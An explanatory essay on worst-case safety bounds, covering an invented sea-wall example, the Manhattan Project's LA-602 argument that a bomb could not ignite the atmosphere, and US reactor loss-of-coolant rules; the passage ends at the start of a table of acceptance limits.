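# Conservative Worst-Case Bounds as a Basis for Confident Safety Conclusions

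## What a worst-case bound is and how it differs from a best estimate

A worst-case bound, or conservative bound, is an upper limit on how bad an outcome can be. An analyst calculates it by giving every uncertain quantity a value at least as bad as the true one could be. If the result is still below the level at which harm begins, the analyst concludes that the activity is safe, without knowing the true values. Physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, used this reasoning to argue that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Nuclear regulators still ask reactor operators for pessimistic accident calculations, and physicists have made similar arguments about particle colliders. More recently, the question has arisen whether anyone can bound what an AI system will do, either to show that it is safe or to show that it is dangerous.

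The usual alternative to a worst-case bound is a best estimate, which uses the most realistic value of each input and usually comes with a stated uncertainty. The two can differ widely. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a Safety Case Forum guide by and for British nuclear operators, gives the example of a worker caught in an accident whose radiation dose is 60 millisieverts when assessed conservatively and 15 as a best estimate. Both figures are valid, since operators can expect a dose of 15 millisieverts while planning for 60.

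Both terms are used loosely in practice. "Best estimate" can mean the average, the middle value or the most common value, and these differ a good deal for lopsided data. The forum recommends the average because it rises as the extreme values get worse. "Conservative" also has a weak sense. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, uses the word in its *Glossary of terms* for an approach whose result should lie on the safe side of the best estimate. A bound requires more than this, because a figure can be worse than the best estimate and still be better than the true value.

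A probability model goes beyond the best estimate by giving each input a range of values, with a probability for each part of the range. The analyst then calculates how often the outcome would cross the danger limit. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Design* starts with the load on a structure and the structure's resistance, and notes that if either can vary, there is some probability that the structure fails.

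### The bound as an inequality

Let x stand for the full list of uncertain inputs, and A for the set of admissible inputs, meaning every combination of values that the analyst is not entitled to rule out. Let H(x) be the harm, or the physical quantity that leads to harm, when the inputs take the values x. Let L be the danger limit. The safety claim is then:

the greatest value of H(x), over all x in A, is less than L.

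The margin is either L minus the greatest harm or L divided by the greatest harm. A best estimate evaluates H only at the most realistic x. A probability model spreads probability over the possible values of x and adds up the probability wherever H(x) reaches L.

The analyst can prove safety without finding the greatest harm exactly, because any number that is at least as large as H(x) throughout A and smaller than L is enough. The arithmetic can be crude as long as every approximation errs upward. If the bound exceeds L, the analyst has failed to show safety but has not shown danger.

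### An invented example: the sea wall

Suppose a town has a sea wall 6 m high and a storm is due tonight. Three things raise the water: the tide, the surge (the extra height that wind and low air pressure give the sea) and the waves. All the figures here are made up.

| Input | Best estimate | Pessimistic value | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tide | 1.0 m | 1.4 m | 0.2 m |
| Surge | 1.5 m | 2.6 m | 0.5 m |
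| Waves | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |
| Total | 3.0 m | 5.0 m | 0.57 m, if independent |

The bound is 1.4 + 2.6 + 1.0 = 5.0 m. Since 5.0 m is less than 6 m, the wall holds with a margin of 1.0 m.

The probability model starts from the best estimate, which puts the top of the wall 3.0 m above the expected water level. It assumes that the three errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with the typical errors in the table as standard deviations. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of the total error is the square root of 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.2², or about 0.57 m. Overtopping would require a total error of more than 3.0 m, or 5.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in ten million under these assumptions.

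Both results suggest that the wall is high enough, but they depend on different assumptions. The same storm drives the surge and the waves, so their errors may well be correlated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the total grows to 0.73 m and the chance of overtopping rises to about one in 50,000, about 200 times the earlier figure. The bound stays at 5.0 m because it already uses the worst-case values for both inputs.

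The worst-case bound of 5.0 m is not a true maximum if the inputs are normally distributed, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. Under that model, the tide alone exceeds its pessimistic value of 1.4 m about one time in 44, and the total exceeds 5.0 m about one time in 4,000. To defend 5.0 m as a maximum, the analyst needs a separate reason to think that each input has a ceiling. Astronomy provides one for the tide, but an equally firm reason is harder to find for the surge.

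Neither calculation includes waves caused by landslides. If there were even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a landslide sending a wave over the wall tonight, that would be about a hundred times the chance of flooding from everything in the original probability model combined.

### The four conditions

The inequality in the example supports a safety conclusion only if the analyst has listed all the mechanisms of harm, chosen inputs that are truly pessimistic, found the worst combination of them, and set the danger limit correctly.

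The list of events left out the landslide. A more pessimistic assumption about the tide does not correct that omission, except by luck, because the formula has no term for a landslide. In *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tells reactor analysts to draw up a comprehensive list of the events that could start an accident, to include operator errors and outside hazards, and to compare the list with those for similar plants. These precautions are sensible, but no procedure can guarantee that a list is complete. Under the guide, the list should include all "credible" failures, and somebody has to judge which failures are credible.

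Pessimistic inputs are hard to choose when the data have a long tail. The Safety Case Forum describes 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste with an average activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity). The highest was 29, so an assumed maximum of 3.4 would have been far too low, even though it is more than ten times the average and covers 99% of the consignments. Wishful thinking can also make inputs too optimistic. The forum describes a safety analyst who learned that a building had had two fires in ten years, argued that new precautions would prevent any more, and assumed one fire in 10,000 years, although the building's record suggested one every five years.

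The worst case for the sea wall is easy to find: every input takes its highest value, because raising any of them raises the water. Many systems do not behave like that. The IAEA warns that pessimistic choices for different inputs can cancel each other out, that values which are pessimistic for one safety criterion may not be so for another, and that testing one input at a time can mislead. Suppose the sea wall can also fail at its foundation, where waves dig away the ground most effectively when the water is low. A high tide is then pessimistic for overtopping but optimistic for the foundation. The Safety Case Forum describes a similar problem at a real plant. The designers of a tank for self-heating radioactive liquid had thought carefully about overheating but much less about overcooling, and they gave the tank enough cooling coils for the highest heat the liquid could produce. The tank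 then ran too cold, so the operators took two of the four coils out of service. A later review found that a disused coil could leak, fill with the liquid and carry it outside the shielding when someone brought the coil back into use.

An analyst may leave out combinations that cannot physically occur, which often makes the bound much tighter. The analyst must then also defend the claim that those combinations are impossible.

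The danger limit, L, can be wrong even when the worst-case bound is right. The sea wall may have sunk since its builders measured it, or it may crack under the pressure of 4.5 m of water, before any comes over the top. In either case the sum of 5.0 m is correct, but the conclusion is unsafe. An OECD text on safety margins explains that reactor regulators set the acceptance limit low enough to make failure below it negligibly likely. Engineers use the term "cliff edge" for a point where a small change in conditions brings an abrupt change in outcome. The Safety Case Forum's example is a tsunami slightly higher than the wall built to stop it. Near a cliff edge, even a small error in L can result in a flooded town.

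### Confidence without precision, and without a probability

A worst-case bound requires only a limit that the true value will not exceed. For tonight's surge, it is enough to know that it will not exceed 2.6 m. Such a limit is often much easier to establish than the value itself. A tank, for example, cannot spill more than it holds, however little anyone understands about how it might rupture. The method's main attraction is that it can work despite this kind of ignorance. The IAEA recalls that reactor analysts adopted fully conservative calculations in the early days to make up for their limited understanding of the physics, and it now reserves them mostly for cases where knowledge and experiments are still limited.

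A bound can still hold despite errors that would spoil a best estimate. In the sea-wall example, the bound would hold even if the surge forecast were too low by 70 percent. The margin adds further protection, since the water would stay below the top of the wall even if all three pessimistic values were almost 20 percent too low.

The bound does not give a probability. The set A contains the inputs that the analyst has not ruled out, but it does not specify how likely each one is. A margin of 1.0 m could go with a one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding or a one-in-a-billion chance, depending on how the water behaves and how careful the analyst was. An upper bound also does not show how far below it the true value lies. When the US Environmental Protection Agency estimates a plausible upper bound on the cancer risk from a chemical, it uses data from the most sensitive sex, strain and species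 of test animal. According to the National Academies, the agency takes the plausible lower bound to be zero unless direct human evidence indicates otherwise. The true risk could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

There is a way to get from a bound to a probability, but it needs something from outside. If all four conditions hold, the harm does not occur. So:

the probability of harm is at most the probability that at least one condition fails.

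The calculation cannot supply the probability on the right-hand side. Someone has to judge how likely it is that the list of mechanisms is incomplete, that a ceiling is too low, or that the theory or arithmetic is wrong. This last possibility, known as argument error, became central to the debate over colliders. A large margin lowers the probability because small mistakes no longer matter, but it protects much less against an omitted mechanism.

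### Margins against variation and margins against the unknown

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of technology, develops this last point in his writing on safety factors. A safety factor expresses a margin as a ratio, the greatest load a structure can take without failing divided by the load it will bear. A bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice its maximum expected load. The sea wall has a factor of 2 against the best estimate (6 divided by 3) and 1.2 against the pessimistic total.

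Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, draws from the engineering literature five things that a safety factor should guard against: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error, for instance in the design. The first two arise from variation. Steel differs from batch to batch and storms differ from year to year, and with enough data an engineer can describe the spread with probabilities. But data tend to be scarce in the extreme tails, where failures happen. Two standard probability curves can fit the same measurements about equally well in the middle and still differ enormously in the tails. Engineers then use a fixed factor in place of the probability they would have preferred to calculate.

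Hansson considers faulty theory, unknown mechanisms and human error different because they are mistakes in the knowledge behind the calculation. He doubts that a calculation could "compensate self-referentially for the possibility that it may itself be wrong". More data on storms would improve the estimated probability of the surge, but would not account for the landslide that nobody thought of.

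Toxicologists arrived at a similar practice. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces it to 1954, when Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive at one hundredth of a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals. Toxicologists now often explain the factor of 100 as 10 for differences between animals and people, times 10 for differences among people. This explanation covers variation, but the size of the remaining risk is still unknown because nobody knows how harm depends on dose at very low doses. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found the same distinction between variation and lack of knowledge in engineering and in toxicology, but no sign of any exchange between the two fields.

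Not everyone accepts that the unknown needs separate treatment. The structural engineering paper *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the safety factor itself varies, that no single value of it has much engineering significance, and that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. This is at least partly right, since two structures with the same safety factor can have very different chances of collapse. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that a Bayesian analysis, in which probabilities express degrees of belief, should in principle account for every uncertainty. He also reports that engineers still rely on other safeguards, such as robust design and quality assurance.

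Hansson replies with the example of a builder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, together with a risk analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, since the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. A defender of probabilities could fairly say that the engineer is assigning a probability to the analysis being wrong and acting on it, but that probability would still be a guess from outside the analysis. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic assessment should be used to set priorities and compare safety measures, and safety factors should be used for dangers to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability.

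This does not determine how large the factor should be. Designers give aircraft wings smaller margins than bridges because a plane has to be light enough to fly, not because less is unknown about wings. Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* accordingly treats such rules as methods for reaching a decision, not as standards of what makes a decision right. A margin also protects only against surprises that affect the quantity it applies to. The spare metre on the sea wall would absorb an unforeseen half-metre of water from any source, but it would not help if an animal burrowed into the foundations.

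## The calculation that ruled out igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might be built. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski attended, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller already hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to start fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, in a tank of deuterium (heavy hydrogen). He then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If that energy made nearby nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world.

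The best-known written answer is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, usually called LA-602. It remained classified until the 1970s. The report dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first nuclear test, so it shows how the physicists defended their conclusion after the event. It is harder to establish what they knew on the day of the test.

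### When a reaction in air can spread

For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air must produce energy faster than it loses it. Fusion produces fast nuclei, which collide with their neighbours and keep the air hot. Air this hot is a plasma, in which electrons have separated from their atoms. These free electrons take up some of the energy and radiate it as X-rays when nuclei deflect them. This radiation, called bremsstrahlung, escapes because air is transparent to it.

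Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates at each temperature T:

safety factor at T = (rate of energy loss at T) ÷ (rate of energy gain at T).

If the safety factor stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out whatever temperature it starts at. This is a worst-case bound in which temperature is one of the uncertain inputs. The calculation did not require knowing how hot a bomb would make the air, because it used the temperature at which the safety factor is lowest.

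They needed to know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but nobody had measured that. Their stated policy was "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable", which led to the following choices.

| Input | Choice in LA-602 | How it exaggerates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness of nitrogen nuclei to react | Full geometric cross-section, about 2 barns | Raises the gain, since many real collisions do not lead to fusion |
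| Energy per reaction | 17.7 MeV every time | Raises the gain, since the other likely outcomes release less |
| Where the products deposit their energy | On the spot | Lowers the loss, since no fast particle escapes into cold air |
| Which particles receive the energy first | The nuclei | Lowers the loss, since the electrons stay cooler and radiate less |
| Other effects that might drain energy from the reaction | Left out where uncertain | Lowers the loss |

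### The gain

A cross-section is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, and a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, roughly the area of a large nucleus. The geometric cross-section treats the nuclei as balls that react whenever they touch. Real nitrogen nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other and need about 8.5 MeV (million electronvolts) to touch. Slower nuclei can still fuse by quantum tunnelling, but the chance of this falls steeply as their energy drops.

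The authors did the calculation in two ways. The milder version reduced the cross-section below the barrier in line with the tunnelling probability, which the physicist George Gamow had worked out. The harsher version ignored the repulsion altogether and kept the cross-section at 2 barns for all energies. The energy gain for each nitrogen nucleus is then:

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, σ is the cross-section, and v is the relative speed of two nuclei. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds at temperature T. The factor of ½ appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei. With σ fixed at 2 barns, the gain is 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, where T is in MeV. At 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, each nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV per microsecond on average.

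The figure of 17.7 MeV is the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Two nitrogen nuclei release more energy if they merge completely into silicon and emit gamma rays. The paper sets this reaction aside because such mergers are rare and because the gamma rays would escape without heating the air. That was a judgement about physics and did not follow from the paper's policy of exaggeration, though it seems safe.

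They also considered other reactions that might add to the gain. Oxygen, carbon and the rare gases have more stable nuclei than nitrogen and would yield comparatively little energy. Hydrogen worried them more, because an explosion over the sea could fill the air with steam. But they expected the cross-section for hydrogen on nitrogen to be only about 1 barn, half of what they had already assumed for nitrogen on nitrogen. The products of the first reactions might also react with fresh nitrogen. For neutrons, the measured cross-section was only about an eighth of a barn even at its peaks. This was their attempt to meet the first of the four conditions for a sound bound, a complete list of mechanisms.

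### The loss

The electrons settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it. Since nuclei pass energy to one another much more easily than to electrons, the electrons can be far cooler than the nuclei. Cooler electrons radiate less, so a calculation that gave both the same temperature would have overstated the energy lost to radiation and made the air look safer than it was.

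At low temperatures the energy loss is thousands of times the gain. The ratio shrinks as the air gets hotter and reaches its minimum, about 1.6, near 10 MeV, where each nitrogen nucleus gains about 1.3 MeV per microsecond and loses about 2.1. The report calls this shrinking ratio the only disquieting feature of the result. It also gives a margin of about 2.5 in a passage on temperatures approaching 10 MeV, which calls for better measurements of the cross-section. The bound has to rest on the lower figure because it must hold even in the worst case.

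A factor of 1.6 is a small margin, since the gain would equal the loss if the true cross-section at 10 MeV were 3.2 barns instead of 2. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the geometric cross-section really is an upper bound. Some nuclear reactions exceed it, because slow neutrons behave as spread-out waves and some nuclei capture them as though the target had an area of thousands of barns. But nitrogen nuclei at these energies have a quantum wavelength much shorter than their own diameter, so treating them as colliding balls is reasonable and the bound has a physical basis.

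The other weak point is the assumption that X-rays, the main source of energy loss, escape. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that they did not escape freely from the Trinity fireball, which was opaque and held its heat in. Even with the radiation trapped, LA-602 indicates that the nitrogen could not supply nearly enough energy to fill the space with radiation at such temperatures. A rough calculation supports this. Fusing all the nitrogen in a cubic metre of air would release about 6 × 10¹³ joules. Shared with trapped radiation, that energy could produce a temperature of only about 17 million degrees, thousands of times too low for the nuclei to overcome their repulsion at any useful rate.

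### The air that a bomb would have to heat

The argument so far does not depend on the bomb, but the authors added a second one that does. They had assumed that the products of each reaction deposit their energy where they form, although a fast alpha particle travels about 57 m through air. In a smaller pocket of hot air, most alpha particles would carry their energy into the surrounding cold air. A bomb would therefore have to heat a sphere at least 57 m in radius to keep the reaction going.

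Such a sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating the nuclei alone to 10 MeV would take about 10²⁰ joules, or about 23,000 megatons of TNT. The Trinity bomb released about 20 kilotons, roughly a millionth of that. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could go into heating the air in this way, so the bomb would fall short by a factor of about a hundred million.

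They were more worried about the hydrogen bomb Teller wanted to build. Burning deuterium loses much less of its energy as radiation, so more would be left to heat the air. They estimated that igniting the atmosphere would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

The sphere can be smaller if the nitrogen turns into oxygen and carbon, because these heavier fragments stop sooner than alpha particles. A radius of 7 m might then be enough, which cuts the volume by a factor of about 540 and the energy needed to heat the nuclei to roughly 40 megatons. The Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba released 50 megatons in 1961. The limited size of bombs therefore gives little protection against this reaction, and the safety argument depends on the ratio of energy losses to gains. The reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, so the lowest safety factor rises from 1.6 to about 2.7 if everything else stays the same.

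A third effect, a form of Compton scattering, makes it harder for a very large explosion to ignite the atmosphere. X-rays leave a small pocket of hot air without hitting anything, but in a large one they collide with hot electrons on the way out and usually gain energy from them, which turns still more of the plasma's energy into radiation. These collisions become more frequent as the hot region grows. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" predicts that they would quench the reaction within a distance that is small compared with the depth of the atmosphere. Its abstract concludes that even bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres could not start a chain reaction in air.

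### What the authors left open

The last page of LA-602 is more cautious than the abstract. The three authors wrote that their arguments made it "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to propagate, and that unlimited propagation was even less likely. But they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

They also mentioned a "distant possibility" that some less simple mode of burning could sustain itself. Their treatment of Compton scattering assumed that the reaction would advance as a flat wave, and they had not examined every other shape. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, left out a reaction that turned out to matter a great deal.

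The remaining reservation concerned the danger limit. The safety factor in LA-602 covered only a reaction that would spread around the world, so one that died out after a few hundred metres would pass the test. LA-602 acknowledged that even this smaller reaction might be catastrophic worldwide, through ground shock and radioactive contamination.

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, had raised a broader doubt in March 1946, when the United States was preparing a series of tests that included an underwater explosion. He wrote to Bethe that the best human intellect "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in such new territory. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he seems to have feared a public backlash against science more than the end of the world.

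### Measuring the nitrogen reaction

The experiments came in the early 1950s, using an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built to measure how often nitrogen, oxygen and other medium-weight nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists there, later recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were of interest. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements by Zucker and others showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the geometric cross-section implies.

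In 1976, Switkowski and colleagues published further measurements of nitrogen fusion at low energies. The cross-section probably never reaches 1 barn, half the value in LA-602. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, halving the cross-section doubles the lowest safety factor to about 3.2. The correction is much larger at the temperatures bombs produce. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. At that temperature, the nuclei most likely to fuse have energies of a few hundred thousand electronvolts, far below the 8.5 MeV barrier.

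The key input had therefore been pessimistic, as believed at the time. But this confirmation came years after the bombs had gone off, and by then weapons had become much larger. Thermonuclear tests reached about 20 megatons, a thousand times the yield of Trinity, and underwater explosions involved denser material containing more hydrogen. Wiescher and Langanke report that a chain reaction remained a concern throughout the test programme. The comparison of energy losses and gains in air was valid at any temperature, but the argument that bombs were too small had to be checked again each time they grew.

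### What would have to be different

The fear returned in public in 1975, when the radiation physicist Horace Dudley described a runaway reaction in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and wanted the calculations redone on a modern computer. Officials asked Roger Batzel, the director of Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, to reassess the danger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his answer that "extremely conservative calculations" had shown that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction, even with bombs of unrealistically high yield.

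In 1979, the Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a full analysis, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves in plane atmospheres*. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had started with the Earth's actual atmosphere, exaggerated its reactivity and found that it still would not burn. Weaver and Wood instead asked what an atmosphere or ocean would have to be like for a detonation to travel through it indefinitely, then checked whether the Earth fits that description.

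The new analysis covered detonations in which the plasma is about as hot as the radiation passing through it, and detonations in which the plasma is much hotter. LA-602 had dealt mainly with the second kind, so the new analysis included more ways a reaction might spread. Nitrogen again failed to meet the conditions for a spreading reaction. The case closest to dangerous was a hypothetical ocean with far more deuterium than the real one.

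In seawater, deuterium makes up about one part in 6,000 of the hydrogen. Weaver and Wood found that an ocean with twenty times as much, one part in 300, could detonate. Setting it off would take an explosion of about 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of Tsar Bomba, which they called "fantastic". The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs released even more energy, something like 120 million megatons, but the oceans it struck had only the ordinary concentration of deuterium.

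This margin is easier to judge than the safety factor of 1.6, which is hard to interpret without following the whole calculation. Chemists can measure how much deuterium the sea contains, and it is clearly not about to gain twenty times more. The result still depends on Weaver and Wood having the physics right, but no longer on a reaction rate that might be off by a factor of two. They also reached a firmer conclusion than LA-602 did, that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could be made to detonate "under any circumstances".

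### What the physicists knew before Trinity

None of this was available in July 1945. Accounts of what the physicists knew at the time come largely from later recollection and do not fully agree.

After Teller raised the question in 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took a train to see Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, at the Michigan lake where Compton had a holiday home. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but 1942 fits better with the Berkeley meeting and Bethe's memory. According to Compton, they decided that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite.

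Bethe meanwhile did his own calculation. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and had quickly persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer. He said Konopinski then did a much better calculation at Los Alamos, and the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. When Horgan asked whether he had thought about igniting the atmosphere at Trinity, Bethe said no, he had been worrying that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail.

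Others were a little less sure. Before the test, Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which everyone took as a joke. James Conant, a wartime leader of American science, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

There is little written evidence from before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on the subject in 1943. In the official history, Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1961), David Hawkins concludes that "science and common sense" had assured that ignition was impossible. But the title page shows that he wrote it in 1946 and 1947, the same period as LA-602, so it is not independent evidence of what people thought in 1945.

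A letter from Teller to Fermi, dated 31 October 1945, is closer to the event. Teller was answering objections to the hydrogen bomb, and he assured Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" that it would ignite the atmosphere. He added that he thought the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, because the conclusions then had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". This does not fit well with Bethe's memory that everything was clear beforehand.

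Teller, however, wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a motive to contrast it with Trinity and so make his present confidence look better founded. The letter is also hard to reconcile with LA-602, in which Teller joined a call for more work less than a year later. Still, he is unlikely to have invented the extrapolations. Wiescher and Langanke similarly point out that without any measured reaction rates, the physicists could not call ignition impossible at the time, even though Bethe's estimates implied that it could not happen.

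The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate Bethe's conclusion from the calculations behind it. He was right that the air would not ignite, and he could have had good grounds for saying so in 1942, because the size of the nucleus sets an upper limit on the reaction rate even when the rate has not been measured. It is less clear whether the early calculations used that limit, or how carefully anyone had checked them by July 1945.

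### Compton's three in a million

Many popular accounts say that the physicists calculated the odds of destroying the world and judged them acceptable. The story goes back to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, based on a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

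Sources disagree about the number. Inside Science reproduces Buck's passage with "three in one million", and Dudley repeated that figure in 1975. Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Horgan's version is probably a slip, since Buck's own words and the dispute that followed in the *Bulletin* both have three in a million.

Probably no one calculated either figure. Bethe replied to Dudley that there had never been such a probability and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He later told Horgan that the fear had stayed in Compton's mind because Compton had never seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations. Philip Ball noted in Nautilus that many of the remarks Buck attributes to Compton repeat, almost word for word, passages from Compton's 1956 memoir, so it is uncertain how much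 of the interview took place as she described it.

The method of LA-602 also makes the figure hard to believe. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a ratio of losses to gains, and such a bound yields a probability only if someone separately judges how likely the argument is to fail. Compton may have had his own judgement of that in mind, or he may only have been naming a risk he would have accepted. Bethe's "simply impossible" departs from the 1946 report in the other direction, since it is a stronger claim than the report's "unreasonable to expect".

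## Reactor safety by prescribed worst-case accidents

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose their own pessimistic assumptions for a question that came up once. A nuclear regulator has to judge dozens of reactors, using calculations from companies that want permission to run them. American regulators therefore selected a small set of severe accidents and wrote into law the pessimistic assumptions for calculating each one and the limits that the result must not exceed. Engineers call these design-basis accidents, because a plant's design must withstand them. They include the ejection of a control rod, which makes the chain reaction surge, and the loss of the water that cools the core.

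The rules for the loss-of-coolant accident are especially detailed. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations) sets the limits, and eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50—ECCS Evaluation Models* contains most of the assumptions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued these rules around the start of 1974, a year before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing. Since 1988 companies have also been allowed to use a realistic model with a stated uncertainty.

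### The accident

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type in the United States, water flows through the core at around 300 °C, and a pressure of about 150 atmospheres keeps it liquid. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding. If a main pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and most of the water escapes as steam and spray within about half a minute. The chain reaction stops because it needs water to slow the neutrons down. But the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of full power. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would still produce around 200, with almost no water in the core. The emergency cooling system has to cover the fuel with water again before the cladding fails.

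Section 50.46 covers breaks up to a "double-ended rupture" of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The pipe, about 30 inches across, breaks completely, and water pours out of both ends. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 proposal to change the rules, confirms that analysts must also assume the plant loses its outside electricity supply. The pumps then depend on the plant's own generators.

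The analyst must also apply the single-failure rule, which means finding the one failure of emergency cooling equipment that would do the most damage and assuming that it happens. This might be a diesel generator that does not start, which disables every pump it powers. NRC staff also told applicants to consider any fault or operator error that moves an electrically operated valve to a harmful position. A plant with only one set of emergency pumps could never pass, so designers must install duplicates. The rule does not cover several independent failures at once, although more than one thing went wrong at both Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

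The rule requires analysts to calculate a range of break sizes and locations because the largest break is not always the worst. This is how it deals with the third condition for a sound bound, that the analyst has found the worst combination. Analysts must also try at least three values, from 0.6 to 1.0, of a coefficient that scales how fast the water escapes, and go lower if the cladding temperature is still rising as the coefficient falls to 0.6. They must assume the coolant pumps are either locked or spinning freely, whichever produces the higher temperature. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the case that oxidised the cladding most was a complete break with the coefficient at 0.8, rather than at 1.0, where the flow is greatest.

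### The prescribed assumptions

Decay heat is the clearest example of prescribed pessimism. Appendix K tells analysts to start from a table that the American Nuclear Society drafted in 1971, to use its values for fuel that has been running forever, and to add 20 percent. They must also assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, in case the instruments read low. If the table gives 3% of full power about two minutes after shutdown, the best estimate for a 3,000-megawatt reactor is at most 90 megawatts. The prescribed figure is:

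3,000 × 1.02 × 0.03 × 1.2 = 110 megawatts.

The extra 20 megawatts could boil away about 9 litres of water every second.

Physicists later measured decay heat more precisely. The NRC's *Item C-5* records that the staff accepted a 1979 standard as technically sound and let companies use it to relax conservative assumptions that the rule did not require. Appendix K still prescribed the additional 20 percent in August 2026. The 2 percent allowance on power has been easier to reduce. In *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed a proposal to relax it. Companies may now assume a lower figure if they show that it covers the uncertainty in their instruments. Many have used that part of the safety margin to run their reactors at slightly higher power.

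In a pressurised water reactor, emergency water enters near the top of the vessel and has to flow down a narrow gap before it can rise through the core. While the original coolant is still escaping, steam rushing up the gap can sweep the emergency water round the vessel and out of the break. For a break on the inlet side, analysts must also subtract all the water injected during this period, as though none of it had reached the core.

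They must also use pessimistic assumptions about how well the remaining water and steam cool the fuel. Ordinary boiling carries heat away very effectively, but once the cladding is too hot for it, the calculation must not assume that it resumes while the original coolant is escaping, even if conditions seem to justify it. Later, when the emergency water is rising through the core at less than an inch per second, the calculation must assume that only steam cools the fuel.

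Not every part of Appendix K is pessimistic. For some stages of cooling, analysts may use a best-estimate formula, one that matches the average of the experimental data. One formula named in the appendix can overstate the cooling, and companies that were using it before October 1988 could keep it until other changes to their model lowered the calculated peak temperature by at least 50 °F. The regulators evidently judged the calculation as a whole and relied on pessimism in some places to cover optimism in others, which may well be reasonable but does not produce a strict bound.

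### The limits

The analyst compares the result with five requirements, three of them numerical.

| Calculated result | Requirement | Damage it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
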